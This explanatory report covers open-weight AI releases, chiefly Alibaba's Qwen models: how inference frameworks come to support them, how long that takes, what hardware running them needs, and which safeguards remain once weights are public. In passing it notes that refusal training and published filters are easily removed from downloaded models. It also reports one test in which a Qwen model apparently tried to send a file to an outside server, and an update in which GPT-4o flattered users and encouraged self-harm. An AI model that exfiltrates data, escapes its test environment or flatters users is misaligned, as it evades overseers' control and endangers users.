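# Open-weight model releases and the speed of third-party inference support: who can run the models and what safety oversight remains

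## What does publishing a model's weights hand over, and what else is needed to run it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, usually without the data or code that produced them. Most of Alibaba's Qwen models are open-weight, and so is OpenAI's gpt-oss. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the parameters private, and outsiders use the model by sending it questions. Once a developer publishes the parameters, anyone with software that supports the model can run it where they like, alter it and pass on copies.

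Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. Someone has to write or adapt inference software for each new model design, and this work is now often finished by the day the developer publishes the weights. How much oversight remains then depends on what the developer has released and what others must supply.

### The files in a release

A working model has two parts, its architecture and its weights (Guo, Sreepathihalli and Song, 2025, *Using KerasHub for easy end-to-end machine learning workflows with Hugging Face*). The architecture, which programmers write as code, is the arrangement of the model's layers and the operations inside them. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* calls it the model's "skeleton". The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts.

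A release consists almost entirely of weights. Qwen's folder for Qwen3-8B, a small model of about eight billion parameters, is typical of what developers put on Hugging Face, a company that runs a large public repository of models. It contains:

- five weight files, about 16.4 gigabytes in all
- a configuration file of 728 bytes, with the name of the architecture and its dimensions
- a tokenizer, the table that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each a number
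- a chat template, which lays a conversation out as one string of text with markers where each speaker begins (here it sits inside the tokenizer's settings; newer releases often have it as a separate file)
- a model card, the page on which the developer describes the model and recommends settings
- a licence

Everything except the weights comes to about 16 megabytes.

The folder has no training data or training code, so the common term "open-source" is wrong for most such models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, sets out a stricter test for AI in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. A developer must share the code that prepared the data, the training code, the parameters and all the training data it may legally pass on, and must describe the rest of the data in detail. When volunteers tried the definition on existing models,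 EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because of missing components or incompatible terms. Some critics want all training data made public, but the Initiative replies that this would shut out fields like medicine, where developers cannot lawfully share the data.

Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's strongest model with public weights, would fail either version. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026), Alibaba has disclosed neither its training data nor its methods. Its custom licence also requires companies that earn more than $50 million a year from selling access to the model to seek separate permission. The lack of disclosure matters for oversight because outsiders can test the finished model and study its inner workings, but cannot look up whether the developer removed, say, virology papers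 from the training text.

### From download to answer

Suppose a company wants to run the downloadable version of that model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which Alibaba published in August 2026. The launch post by the vLLM (2026) team gives a complete example using vLLM, an inference framework (software that loads weights and serves a model). An engineer types one command with the model's name. vLLM then downloads the files from the repository, reads the configuration, selects its own code for that architecture, copies the weights into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs) and listens for requests. This model needs at least two large servers unless the engineer picks a compressed version.

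An application, in this case a few lines of Python, sends a request for three prime numbers above 100. The chat template wraps the request in its markers, and the tokenizer turns the result into numbers. The model's 92 layers then compute a probability for every entry in a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens. The framework picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

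The Python code uses OpenAI's client library, pointed at the local machine, so an application written for OpenAI's service can switch to this model by changing little more than the server address. The example has the word "EMPTY" where a paying customer would enter an account key. No account is needed, and nobody at Alibaba sees the question or can refuse to serve the user.

vLLM is built for data centres, where it combines the requests of many users into shared batches. SGLang does much the same job with an emphasis on quick responses. On home machines people tend to use llama.cpp, a C/C++ program that runs compressed models on a wide range of hardware. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a different role: it is the reference code. Its maintainers write each architecture once and check it against the developer's original results, and the other projects build on that definition, as Hugging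 Face's *Transformers* page explains. Speed is not the point of it. A session description from PyTorch Conference EU (2026) states outright that serving optimizations "are not its focus".

### Why weights do nothing by themselves

A new model can fail at the step where the framework selects its code. A release usually doesn't include a full description of the model's computation. The configuration file gives the name of an architecture, such as "llama", and the installed software supplies the rest. Most frameworks support only a fixed list of these names, according to *Hugging Face Model Repositories* by the programmer Jifeng Wu (jifengwu2k, 2026). Each architecture has its own loading code, written to match how the files label their blocks of numbers and the shape of each block.

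A name that is not on the list produces an error message. In 2024 the user AIGUYCONTENT reported this error for Meta's model Chameleon in *Error*, a Hugging Face discussion thread. The user had the weights, 88 gigabytes of graphics memory and an updated copy of Transformers, but could not load the model because the maintainers had not yet merged the code for it. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* page lists the same message for DeepSeek V3.2, with advice to upgrade.

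There are partial workarounds when a framework lacks native code for a model. A developer can put its own Python code in the repository, and Transformers will download and run it if the user allows it, but the user then has to trust a stranger's program. That code also doesn't carry over reliably to other frameworks. jifengwu2k writes that a fast and correct port often requires someone to rewrite the architecture by hand, convert the weights and compare the outputs with the original's. Hugging Face's *Transformers as modeling backend* describes another option, which lets vLLM and SGLang use a Transformers model definition directly instead of waiting for native code.

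Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B needed none of this, because it reuses the architecture of Qwen3.5, which vLLM could already run. It had day-0 support, meaning that an inference framework could run it on the day Alibaba published the weights. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Qwen3.8* (2026) announced the same for SGLang. Sometimes day-0 support exists only in a development build, a version that the maintainers have not yet put into a regular release. Support delay is the number of days from publication of the weights to the first public code that runs them correctly in a given framework. It is negative if the code came first.

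### Large models, compressed copies and altered copies

Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its layers contain 512 blocks of parameters, called experts. According to Qwen's model card, ten of them process each token, along with one that is always used. The model therefore has 95 billion active parameters per token, about 4 percent of its 2.4 trillion total. This reduces computation, but all the experts still have to be in memory because the next token may need different ones.

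Quantization saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, though it may reduce quality. Inferact, a company that works with the vLLM team, made a 4-bit version of the model that fits on one server instead of two. In vLLM's comparison, it scored 92.2% on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, against 87.8% for the 8-bit version. Rounding a model's weights should not make it better at mathematics, and with thirty problems and three attempts at each, the difference is only four answers out of ninety. The test found no loss in quality, but it is too small to rule out a modest one.

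Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on new examples. It needs far less data and computing power than the original training did. A copy that someone has fine-tuned, quantized or merged with another model is called a derivative. Guo and colleagues point to more than 600 fine-tuned versions of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, all with the original architecture. Once a framework's maintainers have added support for a model, the framework can run its fine-tuned derivatives without further work from them, including any whose makers have trained the refusals out.

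### Release is not access

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between release, which makes a component such as the weights available, and access, which is whether people can use it in practice. It divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (skills, tools and interfaces) and utility (whether the model does what people need, for instance in their language). Meta released Llama 3.1 405B to everyone, but the paper estimates that the GPUs to run it cost at least $200,000, so far more people could download it than could use it.

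An inference framework adds nothing to what the developer released, but it changes who can use the model. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that malicious actors have the same access to open tools as students and startups.

How a user accesses a model also affects who controls it while it runs. A user of Qwen3.8 has three options, and the first is Alibaba's own service. The hosted Qwen3.8-Max accepts images and handles much longer inputs by default than the public weights, which are text-only. But the user depends on Alibaba, which can monitor traffic and block accounts. Models behind such a service can also change without notice.

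Inference hosts, such as Baseten, are companies that run open-weight models on their own machines and sell access to them. Baseten's published settings for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B load the weights from Hugging Face and serve them with a special vLLM build that includes fixes not yet in a regular release. The host, not Alibaba, receives the prompts. Customers can choose a host by its privacy practices, including one that keeps no customer data, because any host may serve the weights within the terms of the licence.

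The last option is to run the model oneself, or self-host. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the attraction of self-hosting as sending no data back to the developer and using a model that the developer cannot alter or discontinue. Solaiman and colleagues also count the use of rented cloud machines as self-hosting, where the customer still operates the model but on someone else's hardware.

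| | Developer's service | Inference host | One's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the prompts | The developer | The host, under its own privacy terms | Whoever operates the machine |
| Who can change the model | The developer | The host | The user |
| Who can withdraw it | The developer | The host, for its own customers only | Nobody but the user |
| Who decides on monitoring and filters | The developer | The host | The user |

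### What the developer cannot take back

The bottom row of the table covers system-level safeguards, which are protections around the model, such as monitoring, filters and account bans, that are controlled by whoever runs it. Weight-level safeguards are trained into the parameters, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests or a lack of hazardous knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly separates techniques for building safer models from monitoring and control. Only weight-level safeguards come with the downloaded weights. A developer may publish a filter alongside them, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. AISI finds that refusal training, a weight-level safeguard, is often easy to reverse.

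A developer that discovers a problem after publishing a model's weights can do little about it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. A repository can take a model down, which makes it harder to find, but existing copies still work and their owners can share them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, calls open-weight releases "one-directional". A company can publish a closed model's weights at any time,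 but it cannot recall them afterwards.

Developers therefore have to make the important decisions before publication. They can choose a staged release, which widens access in steps, for example from vetted testers to a monitored service to public weights. They can also do worst-case testing, which measures a model's dangerous capabilities after testers have deliberately removed its safeguards, since some users will remove them anyway. The results then need to be compared with what existing models and tools already make possible. The risk a release adds beyond that baseline is its marginal risk, which can be small even when the model is dangerous in absolute terms. Part of the baseline is the capability lag, the time by which open-weight models trail the best closed models on a given measure. During that lag, people can reach the newest capabilities only through services whose operators can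 still watch for misuse and cut users off.

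## How soon can others run a new model, and what decides the delay?

If a new model closely resembles one that a framework already runs, the framework can usually run it on the day of release. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on 12 August 2026, and both vLLM and SGLang could run it that day. New architectures can take much longer. When Alibaba released Qwen3-Next in September 2025, vLLM could run it immediately, but llama.cpp users waited about eleven weeks for working code in the main version.

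The delay depends mostly on how much of the model's design the inference framework already supports, and on whether the people writing the new code can test it on the real weights before the release.

### From reference code to stable release

Developers usually add support for a model architecture to a framework through a pull request, a proposed code change that maintainers review before merging it into the main version. In February 2026 the contributor JJJYmmm (2026), in *[MODEL] support qwen3.5 series*, proposed code for running Qwen3.5 in llama.cpp. JJJYmmm probably belonged to the Qwen team, since they had preview weights from the team and mentioned a decision that "we" made about the official files.

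Porting starts from reference code, in this case the model's Transformers version. With that code alone, a programmer can draft much of the port but cannot tell whether it works.

The next step is weight conversion. llama.cpp uses its own file format, GGUF, so someone has to write a converter that finds every block of numbers in the developer's files and puts it where the new code expects it. Qwen3-Next's files combined several quantities that llama.cpp needs separately. JJJYmmm saw a volunteer's attempt to improve the llama.cpp code for that model, which led Alibaba's Qwen team to split the quantities into four blocks in the official Qwen3.5 weights.

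New operations then need kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU. Qwen3-Next was difficult mainly because of its attention, the operation through which each token draws on the tokens before it. Standard attention stores a key and a value (two lists of numbers) for every earlier token and compares the new token with all of them, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. Many of Qwen3-Next's layers use a different method, Gated DeltaNet. It keeps a single matrix $S$ of fixed size and updates it at each token $t$:

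$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

The model uses the current token to compute a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$, a query $q_t$ and two numbers between 0 and 1, $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$. The number $\alpha_t$ makes old content fade, and $\beta_t$ sets how much of the content stored under $k_t$ the model replaces with $v_t$. The model then uses the query to read the output $o_t$ from the matrix $S$. Since $S$ never grows, long texts need much less memory.

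A simple loop over the tokens gives the right answer, but it is slow on long prompts because the steps must run one after another. Fast kernels therefore process tokens in chunks. Within a chunk, each token's update depends on the earlier ones, which produces a triangular system of equations that the kernel must solve. llama.cpp's maintainers did not merge a kernel for solving these systems on NVIDIA GPUs until 28 November 2025. It ran about twice as fast as the optimized CPU version.

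The mix of two attention types also complicates memory. A framework allocates GPU memory in blocks. Standard attention needs more blocks as the text grows, while Gated DeltaNet needs a fixed amount of memory. The vLLM team solved this by resizing the blocks so that both types of layer fill the same amount of physical memory. The team took the Gated DeltaNet kernels from an existing project, Flash Linear Attention. Expert routing, which picks the experts for each token and sends the token's data to them, also needs kernels, but vLLM already had efficient ones.

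An assistant also needs a chat template and a tool-call parser, which finds the model's requests to use tools, such as a web search, and converts them into a form other programs can act on. According to llama.cpp's release notes, Step-3.5-Flash, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, wrote tool calls in the same format as an earlier Qwen model, but its template lacked the markers llama.cpp used to recognise that format. llama.cpp fell back on the wrong parser, and some templates crashed. A model with this problem can chat normally but fail at tasks that require tools.

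Before anyone relies on the port, its developers have to run the same inputs through it and the reference code and compare the numbers. Short trials, such as asking for the capital of France, can miss faults that appear only in longer output. While the llama.cpp code for Qwen3-Next was unfinished, a team that publishes quantized models told SkyMind, in *Qwen/Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking*, that it would hold back its files until the maintainers had merged the code. Even the smaller models' output broke down completely after 139 tokens, and the larger models' output broke down sooner. The team blamed a loss of numerical precision.

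Review can be quick if the code is in good shape. JJJYmmm opened the Qwen3.5 pull request on 9 February, and the maintainers merged it the next day. Before the merge, Georgi Gerganov, who founded llama.cpp, noticed that the code copied data needlessly because the converter stored some weights in an unsuitable order. Fixing this later would have made every existing Qwen3.5 file in llama.cpp's format obsolete, but none were in circulation yet, so JJJYmmm changed the order, generated new files and tested them again. Another reviewer apologised for not having time to look deeper and relied on the two colleagues who had.

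Merged code still has to reach users in a packaged version. Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, and llama.cpp's maintainers merged support for it that day, but they had just issued a build without it. Users of that build got the error "unknown model architecture", as a developer at Unsloth noted in a change linked from llama.cpp's *model* (2026). The merged code could handle images but not audio. Two days later, the maintainers added a dedicated parser for Gemma 4's output in llama.cpp's *common : add gemma 4 specialized parser* (2026).

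### What a reused architecture skips

A model that keeps its predecessor's architecture can produce correct output without new reference code, converters or kernels. vLLM's setup pages *Qwen/Qwen3.5-35B-A3B* and *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* list the same minimum version of the framework, 0.17.0, so anyone who had installed it for Qwen3.5 could load Qwen3.6 without upgrading. vLLM's *Qwen3.5 & Qwen3.6 Usage Guide* covers both in one set of instructions. A user in the NVIDIA forum thread *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed* (2026) posted speed measurements dated 16 April 2026, the day of Qwen3.6's release.

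Sometimes inference software needs only a chat template to support a new model. In November 2025 a user asked llama.cpp's maintainers to support VibeThinker-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Others pointed out that it has the same architecture as Qwen2.5, which llama.cpp already ran, so only the template was missing.

Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B also reused existing parsers. vLLM's launch command selects the same two that AMD's instructions for Qwen3.5 selected six months earlier. NVIDIA and Inferact still wrote new kernels for both types of attention and for expert routing, and looked for the best way to divide the model among many GPUs. AMD sped up its own versions of the kernels. The model could answer correctly without this work, but the work made it faster and cheaper to serve, which matters more as models get larger.

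Many cases fall between a new architecture and a reused one. Qwen3.5 kept Gated DeltaNet from Qwen3-Next, but it split text into tokens and encoded positions differently, and it came in both mixture-of-experts and dense versions. JJJYmmm called the earlier Qwen3-Next port "a huge stepping stone".

### Support delays for Qwen models

The table gives support delays in days. For llama.cpp, the delay ends when maintainers merge the code into the main version, because few people build an unfinished pull request themselves. A dash means there is no dated evidence.

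| Model | Weights published | Architecture | vLLM | SGLang | llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | September 2025 | New | 0, development build | – | About 77 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 16 February 2026 | Developed from Qwen3-Next | −5 or earlier, development build | −1 or earlier, development build | −6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16 April 2026 | Same as Qwen3.5 | 0, same minimum version as Qwen3.5 | 0 | – |
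| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 12 August 2026 | Same as Qwen3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 26 August 2026 | New, a preview of Qwen4 | – | 0 | Between 0 and about 9 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | By 4 December 2026 | Previewed in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Supported by 4 December | Supported by 4 December | Supported by 4 December |

The longest and best-documented delay was in llama.cpp's support for Qwen3-Next. The newsletter *Weekly GitHub Report for Llama.cpp* (Weekly Project News, 2025) reports that by the week of 8 to 15 September, users had asked for support and tried to convert the files, but ran into stalls and quantization problems. Contributors explained that conversion was useless without new kernels and expected adding support to take months. In mid-October, the only way to run the model in llama.cpp was to build the unfinished pull request 16095.

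The history of the merged code, llama.cpp's *model : Qwen3 Next*, shows some of the difficulty. One entry reads "Did someone transpose the SOLVE_TRI result matrix? Perhaps..." and another is labelled "BROKEN". The merge almost certainly happened around 28 November. Unsloth published quantized files for home use that day, according to LLM Daily (2025), and Weekly Project News gives the same date for the GPU kernel that solves the triangular equations. That puts the delay at 74 to 81 days, depending on which day of the release week in September Alibaba published the model, and matches the contributors' forecast of months.

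The main evidence on vLLM and SGLang support for Qwen3.5 comes from AMD (2026), which published instructions for running the model on the day it was released. The instructions use development builds of vLLM from 11 February and SGLang from 15 February, so both frameworks had the code to run the model before its weights were public.

Sources disagree about whether llama.cpp has merged support for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. An unsigned news item online by 27 August, *llama.cpp Merges Support for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next Model*, reports that it has. But Myric warns in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-APEX-GGUF* that the main version lacks the model's architecture and that support exists only in the unmerged pull request 27742. That warning was still up on 1 September. The instructions in *Qwen3.8 Flash Next GGUF* also tell users to fetch the pull request.

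Myric's account deserves more weight than the news item because Myric had converted the model and describes the code in detail. But it is undated and may be out of date. In *Whittle-Next-27B-A3B*, logic65 reports running a different model with the same architecture on 4 September on "stock llama.cpp, no patches", so the maintainers must have merged the code by about then. Even if they took until that date, the delay was nine days, roughly an eighth of the delay for Qwen3-Next.

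TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) lists five programs that can run the model: the three in the table, plus Ollama, which is popular on home computers, and MLX, which runs on Apple machines. The article was published on 4 December and doesn't say when each program began supporting the model, so it cannot show whether any of them was a day or two late.

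### The people who write the code

vLLM has companies behind it. For Qwen3-Next, the vLLM team thanked nine people from other organisations by name. They included engineers from NVIDIA and Red Hat who tested the model, one from IBM Research who worked on memory management, and a researcher from Flash Linear Attention who checked the kernels and improved their numerical accuracy. Meta and Roblox, which are among vLLM's users, gave feedback. Inferact has since joined with a commercial interest of its own. SGLang, whose announcements come from the research organisation LMSYS, draws on chipmakers in a similar way.

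llama.cpp relies more on individual contributors, many of whom appear only under usernames. One of them, pwilkin, wrote the Qwen3-Next port, and a few regular maintainers reviewed it. They have a lot else to read. In the last week of November 2025, contributors to the project opened 49 pull requests and closed 74, according to Weekly Project News. The changes covered graphics cards from several manufacturers, phone chips, and processors that few people outside data centres have heard of. Support for so many kinds of hardware is the reason people choose llama.cpp, and it also makes a new operation expensive to add, since each type of hardware may need its own kernel.

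This difference in staffing probably explains much of the gap between vLLM and llama.cpp in supporting Qwen3-Next. vLLM's team could use existing kernels for data-centre GPUs and had help from specialists at several companies. llama.cpp has its own library of operations and could not use those kernels, so its contributors had to write the missing operations themselves.

### What shortens the delay

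Early access to the weights helps most. Before JJJYmmm's pull request, pwilkin had drafted two versions of Qwen3.5 support without seeing the real files. JJJYmmm found that they still needed a lot of work, including on image input, the vocabulary and the mapping of weights. With preview weights, JJJYmmm could finish and test these parts before the release. Inference hosts also get early copies. The vLLM team thanks DigitalOcean and Together AI, which rent out computing power, for early testing of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Several organisations outside Alibaba may therefore have run a model before its release.

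It also helps when the model's developer writes the port. In September 2025, llama.cpp users complained that nobody had opened a pull request for Qwen3-Next. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next soon had two. According to Myric, an author on the Qwen side closed one in favour of the other so that contributors could combine their efforts. Support came sooner, but the remaining pull request lacked multi-token prediction at that point, which the closed one had handled.

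Chipmakers contribute engineers because they lose sales when a popular model runs badly on their hardware. AMD worked with the Qwen team on Qwen3.5 and had its code in the frameworks by release day. AMD could reuse some of the Gated DeltaNet kernels, which were already written in Triton, a programming language that works on both NVIDIA and AMD GPUs.

Alibaba has also twice moved the slow part of the work earlier by publishing a preview model with a new architecture a few months before the main family that uses it. Qwen3-Next came out five months before Qwen3.5. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next came out in August 2026, a little over three months before the first public weights of Qwen4. According to SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, the stated purpose of the August preview was to give developers time to prepare for Qwen4.

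The preview has real novelties to prepare for. The Qwen team's description, reproduced in Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF*, lists three:

- sparse attention, which selects small blocks of earlier text to look at, so that the model does not have to read all of it
- a wider main data path through the layers, with learned gates that control what each layer reads and writes
- a lookup table of 51 billion parameters, indexed by short sequences of tokens, of which the model reads only a few rows at a time

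When Qwen4-35B-A3B appeared with linear and sparse attention and a table of the same kind, the frameworks' maintainers had already dealt with these features once. A main release can therefore have no delay even though its preview took weeks of work. The preview's delay is the better measure of how long outsiders need to get a truly new design running.

AI coding tools should also speed up porting, but the evidence is indirect. David Aylward, who publishes as logic65, names Anthropic's Claude as co-author of a model that fits the parameters of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B into the architecture of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Aylward says they designed, debugged and verified it in "two days and a night" on one rented GPU, including the programs that train and export the model. So one person with a small budget could work with the new architecture about a week after its release. But llama.cpp already supported the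 format by then, and adding that support would have been a different job. If AI tools make ports quicker to write, the main limit may become the time of reviewers, such as the one who apologised to JJJYmmm, unless maintainers use AI for some of the checking too.

### What "day 0" can leave out

Companies that claim release-day support offer quite different levels of it. On release day, AMD's users needed a development build to run Qwen3.5, and those using vLLM also needed an unreleased version of Transformers. AMD promised that the next regular versions would work without these extra steps. Its announcement covered three series of data-centre GPUs but no home hardware.

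Early support can also lack features. vLLM ran Qwen3-Next on release day in a nightly build, an automatic daily snapshot of the unreleased code. Automatic prefix caching, which saves a server from reprocessing the same opening text for every request, was still on the to-do list for this type of model, as was further work on the Gated DeltaNet kernels.

A new model can take months to reach full speed. llama.cpp's maintainers merged support for Qwen3-Next in November 2025, but they didn't reorganise the computation to remove unnecessary copying until February 2026 (listed in llama.cpp's notes under build b8053). *Llama.cpp Update Boosts Qwen3.5*, a news item about the change, reports that the output of a model with the same architecture rose from 87 to 119 tokens per second on a machine with two professional graphics cards, which means early users had been getting less than three quarters of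 the speed their hardware allowed.

Multi-token prediction also speeds up a model. An extra layer predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them together, which is faster than producing tokens one at a time. Myric found that the converter for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next dropped this layer without a warning, so the main model still ran but without this speedup.

Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that extensive support can be ready on release day even when the developer has published no preview. The model was released on 15 July 2026 with 975 billion parameters and several unusual components, including its own method for tracking token positions. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) announces day-0 support in Transformers, SGLang, vLLM and llama.cpp. Transformers added support in a stable version released the same day. vLLM users needed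 a nightly build until version 0.26 came out, and had to enable parsers written for Inkling. Users of Hugging Face's partner hosts could not yet send the model audio, although audio was one of its main attractions. All four claims of day-0 support were fair under the definition used here, but a company that installs only stable versions would have had to wait to run Inkling in vLLM.

SGLang's *Day-0 Model Support*, a dated list of more than fifty models, isn't a good source for measuring delays because it includes only models that SGLang supports and omits any it failed to support. For example, Qwen's own benchmark comparisons include a model called Qwen3.7-Plus, but the list has no Qwen3.7 model. A reader can't tell from the list whether SGLang's developers missed a release or Alibaba never published the weights.

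The dates are also not always release dates. The list dates DeepSeek-R1 to 26 March 2025, two months after DeepSeek published it. Other evidence, such as AMD's announcement for Qwen3.5 and the forum user's measurements for Qwen3.6, supports some of the dates for the Qwen models in the table. SGLang's zero delay for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, however, is based on SGLang's own label.

### What Alibaba publishes, and why it kept Qwen4-Max

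Between February and August 2026, SGLang added eight Qwen entries to its list. The smallest models, from the Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 generations, have 27 billion parameters, and the flagship, the largest, has 2.4 trillion. Few developers have published so many sizes so regularly.

Qwen's smaller models tend to come under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work with few conditions. Jetson AI Lab's *Qwen3.5 35B-A3B* lists it for that model, logic65 lists it for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.8-27B, and TechNode lists it for Qwen4-35B-A3B. The larger August flagship has the custom licence that requires companies with large revenues from selling access to get permission. Alibaba places more restrictions on the model that a rival cloud company could sell in competition with it than on the models that people can run themselves.

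Alibaba says it releases previews to get feedback on new designs and to prepare developers for the next model family. It also seems to care a great deal about adoption, since it rearranged its weight files to suit llama.cpp, which hobbyists use to run models. Wide use brings free engineering from chipmakers and volunteers, and some people who start with a small free model may later pay for a large hosted one. Alibaba does sell hosted versions of its models, but the sales motive is an inference from its conduct.

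On 16 November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max but did not release the weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max flagship AI model without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same number as the August flagship. Customers pay $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. On Alibaba's internal test of office work, the average cost per task was $1.67, down from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max.

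The decision was less of a break from earlier Qwen flagships than Stan's article makes it sound. In August the vLLM team had described Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B as the first Max-class model with open weights, so Alibaba opened its top tier once and then went back to keeping those weights closed.

Alibaba may have withheld the weights for commercial reasons. If they were public, inference hosts could sell the same model and push down Alibaba's prices, and a licence only partly prevents this. Safety may also have been a reason. Stan reports that Alibaba removed training data meant to improve the model's cyberattack skills, and added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In October the Canadian developer Cohere had said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. But these facts don't show that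 safety decided the matter, since a company might take the same precautions with a model it planned to publish. Less than three weeks later Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, so it has not given up on open weights. The commercial explanation fits somewhat better because it also accounts for the August licence.

Missing software is no longer much of an obstacle to running Qwen4-Max, because the frameworks can already run Qwen4-35B-A3B. If the larger model has the same architecture, anyone with the hardware who obtained the weights, through a later release or theft, could probably run it within days.

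## Who has the means to run these models?

Once an inference framework supports a model, memory is the main limit on who can run it. Qwen4-35B-A3B fits on one gaming graphics card. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, the largest Qwen model with public weights, needs at least one server that costs more than half a million dollars, though anyone can use it through an inference host for a few dollars a day.

### How much memory a model needs

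The weights take up roughly the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. The text in progress needs room too:

$$M \approx \frac{N b}{8} + mT$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $b$ is the number of bits used to store each one, $T$ is the number of tokens the machine holds in memory for all its users, and $m$ is the memory each token takes.

Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B's weights need about 2,400 GB of memory at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter and about 1,200 GB at 4 bits. Thunder Compute (2026), a GPU rental company, lists NVIDIA's B300 at 288 GB of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 2,304 GB. The 8-bit weights exceed that by about 100 GB, even without the additional memory needed to process prompts, while the 4-bit weights leave about 1,100 GB free. vLLM's instructions likewise call for two servers, or one for the 4-bit version. The 16-bit weights would take about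 4,800 GB, slightly more than two servers hold.

A 35-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter needs about 17.5 GB of memory. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, the top gaming card, has 32 GB. TechNode lists Qwen4-35B-A3B's lookup table and multi-token prediction layer separately from its 35 billion parameters, so that model needs somewhat more than 17.5 GB.

The rule works well in practice. On Qwen's discussion page for the 8-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B, one user reports that the model took up 28.5 GB after loading, compared with a predicted 27 GB. Another user measured that the rest of a 96 GB card could hold about 1.7 million tokens of text. That is roughly 33 kilobytes per token, so one conversation that fills the model's 262,144-token limit takes about 9 GB. For conversations of moderate length, Thunder Compute suggests adding 20 to 30 percent to the size of the weights.

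### Why few active parameters don't save memory

A model does about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. For Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, that means about 190 billion operations per token, compared with 4.8 trillion if it used all its parameters. The skipped experts still have to stay in memory because later tokens will soon need them. If each token's ten experts were chosen at random from the 512 in a layer, independently of other tokens, the share still unused after $n$ tokens would be $(502/512)^n$. This share would be 14 percent after 100 tokens and 2 percent after 200, so a single paragraph would use nearly all the experts.

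A user willing to wait could keep the experts on a disk and load them when needed. The active parameters come to 47.5 GB per token at 4 bits, and a fast drive reads perhaps 10 GB a second, so a thousand-token answer could take an hour or more even if some of the weights stayed in memory. That speed is enough to try the model out, but not to have it write software.

Models with few active parameters run faster on small machines because the processor has to read every active weight from memory for each token. At 4 bits, that is about 1.5 GB per token for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 13.5 GB for the dense Qwen3.6-27B. Using a method that drafts several tokens at a time, the Japanese technology company Classmethod (2026) ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on NVIDIA's DGX Spark desktop machine at 108 tokens per second, which is much faster than anyone reads.

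### Four groups of users

The table uses prices from October and November 2026, and allows 25 percent of extra memory for text.

| | Hardware | Cost | What it can run | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home users | A gaming card with up to 32 GB | From $6,599 to buy an RTX 5090, or $0.72 an hour to rent one | Up to about 50 billion parameters at 4 bits | Installing an application |
| Small firms and laboratories | One card with 80 to 96 GB | $3.92 an hour for an 80 GB H100, about $2,900 a month | Up to about 120 billion parameters at 4 bits, or a smaller model for many people at once | Running a Linux server |
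| Large organisations | One or two eight-GPU servers | $550,000 to $650,000 per server, or about $75 an hour | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | A team of engineers, plus liquid cooling if they own the server |
| Customers of inference hosts | Any computer | $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | A few lines of code, or none with a ready-made application |

The rental prices are medians from the *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), which tracks posted prices at 75 companies. They leave out negotiated contracts, and individual offers vary a lot.

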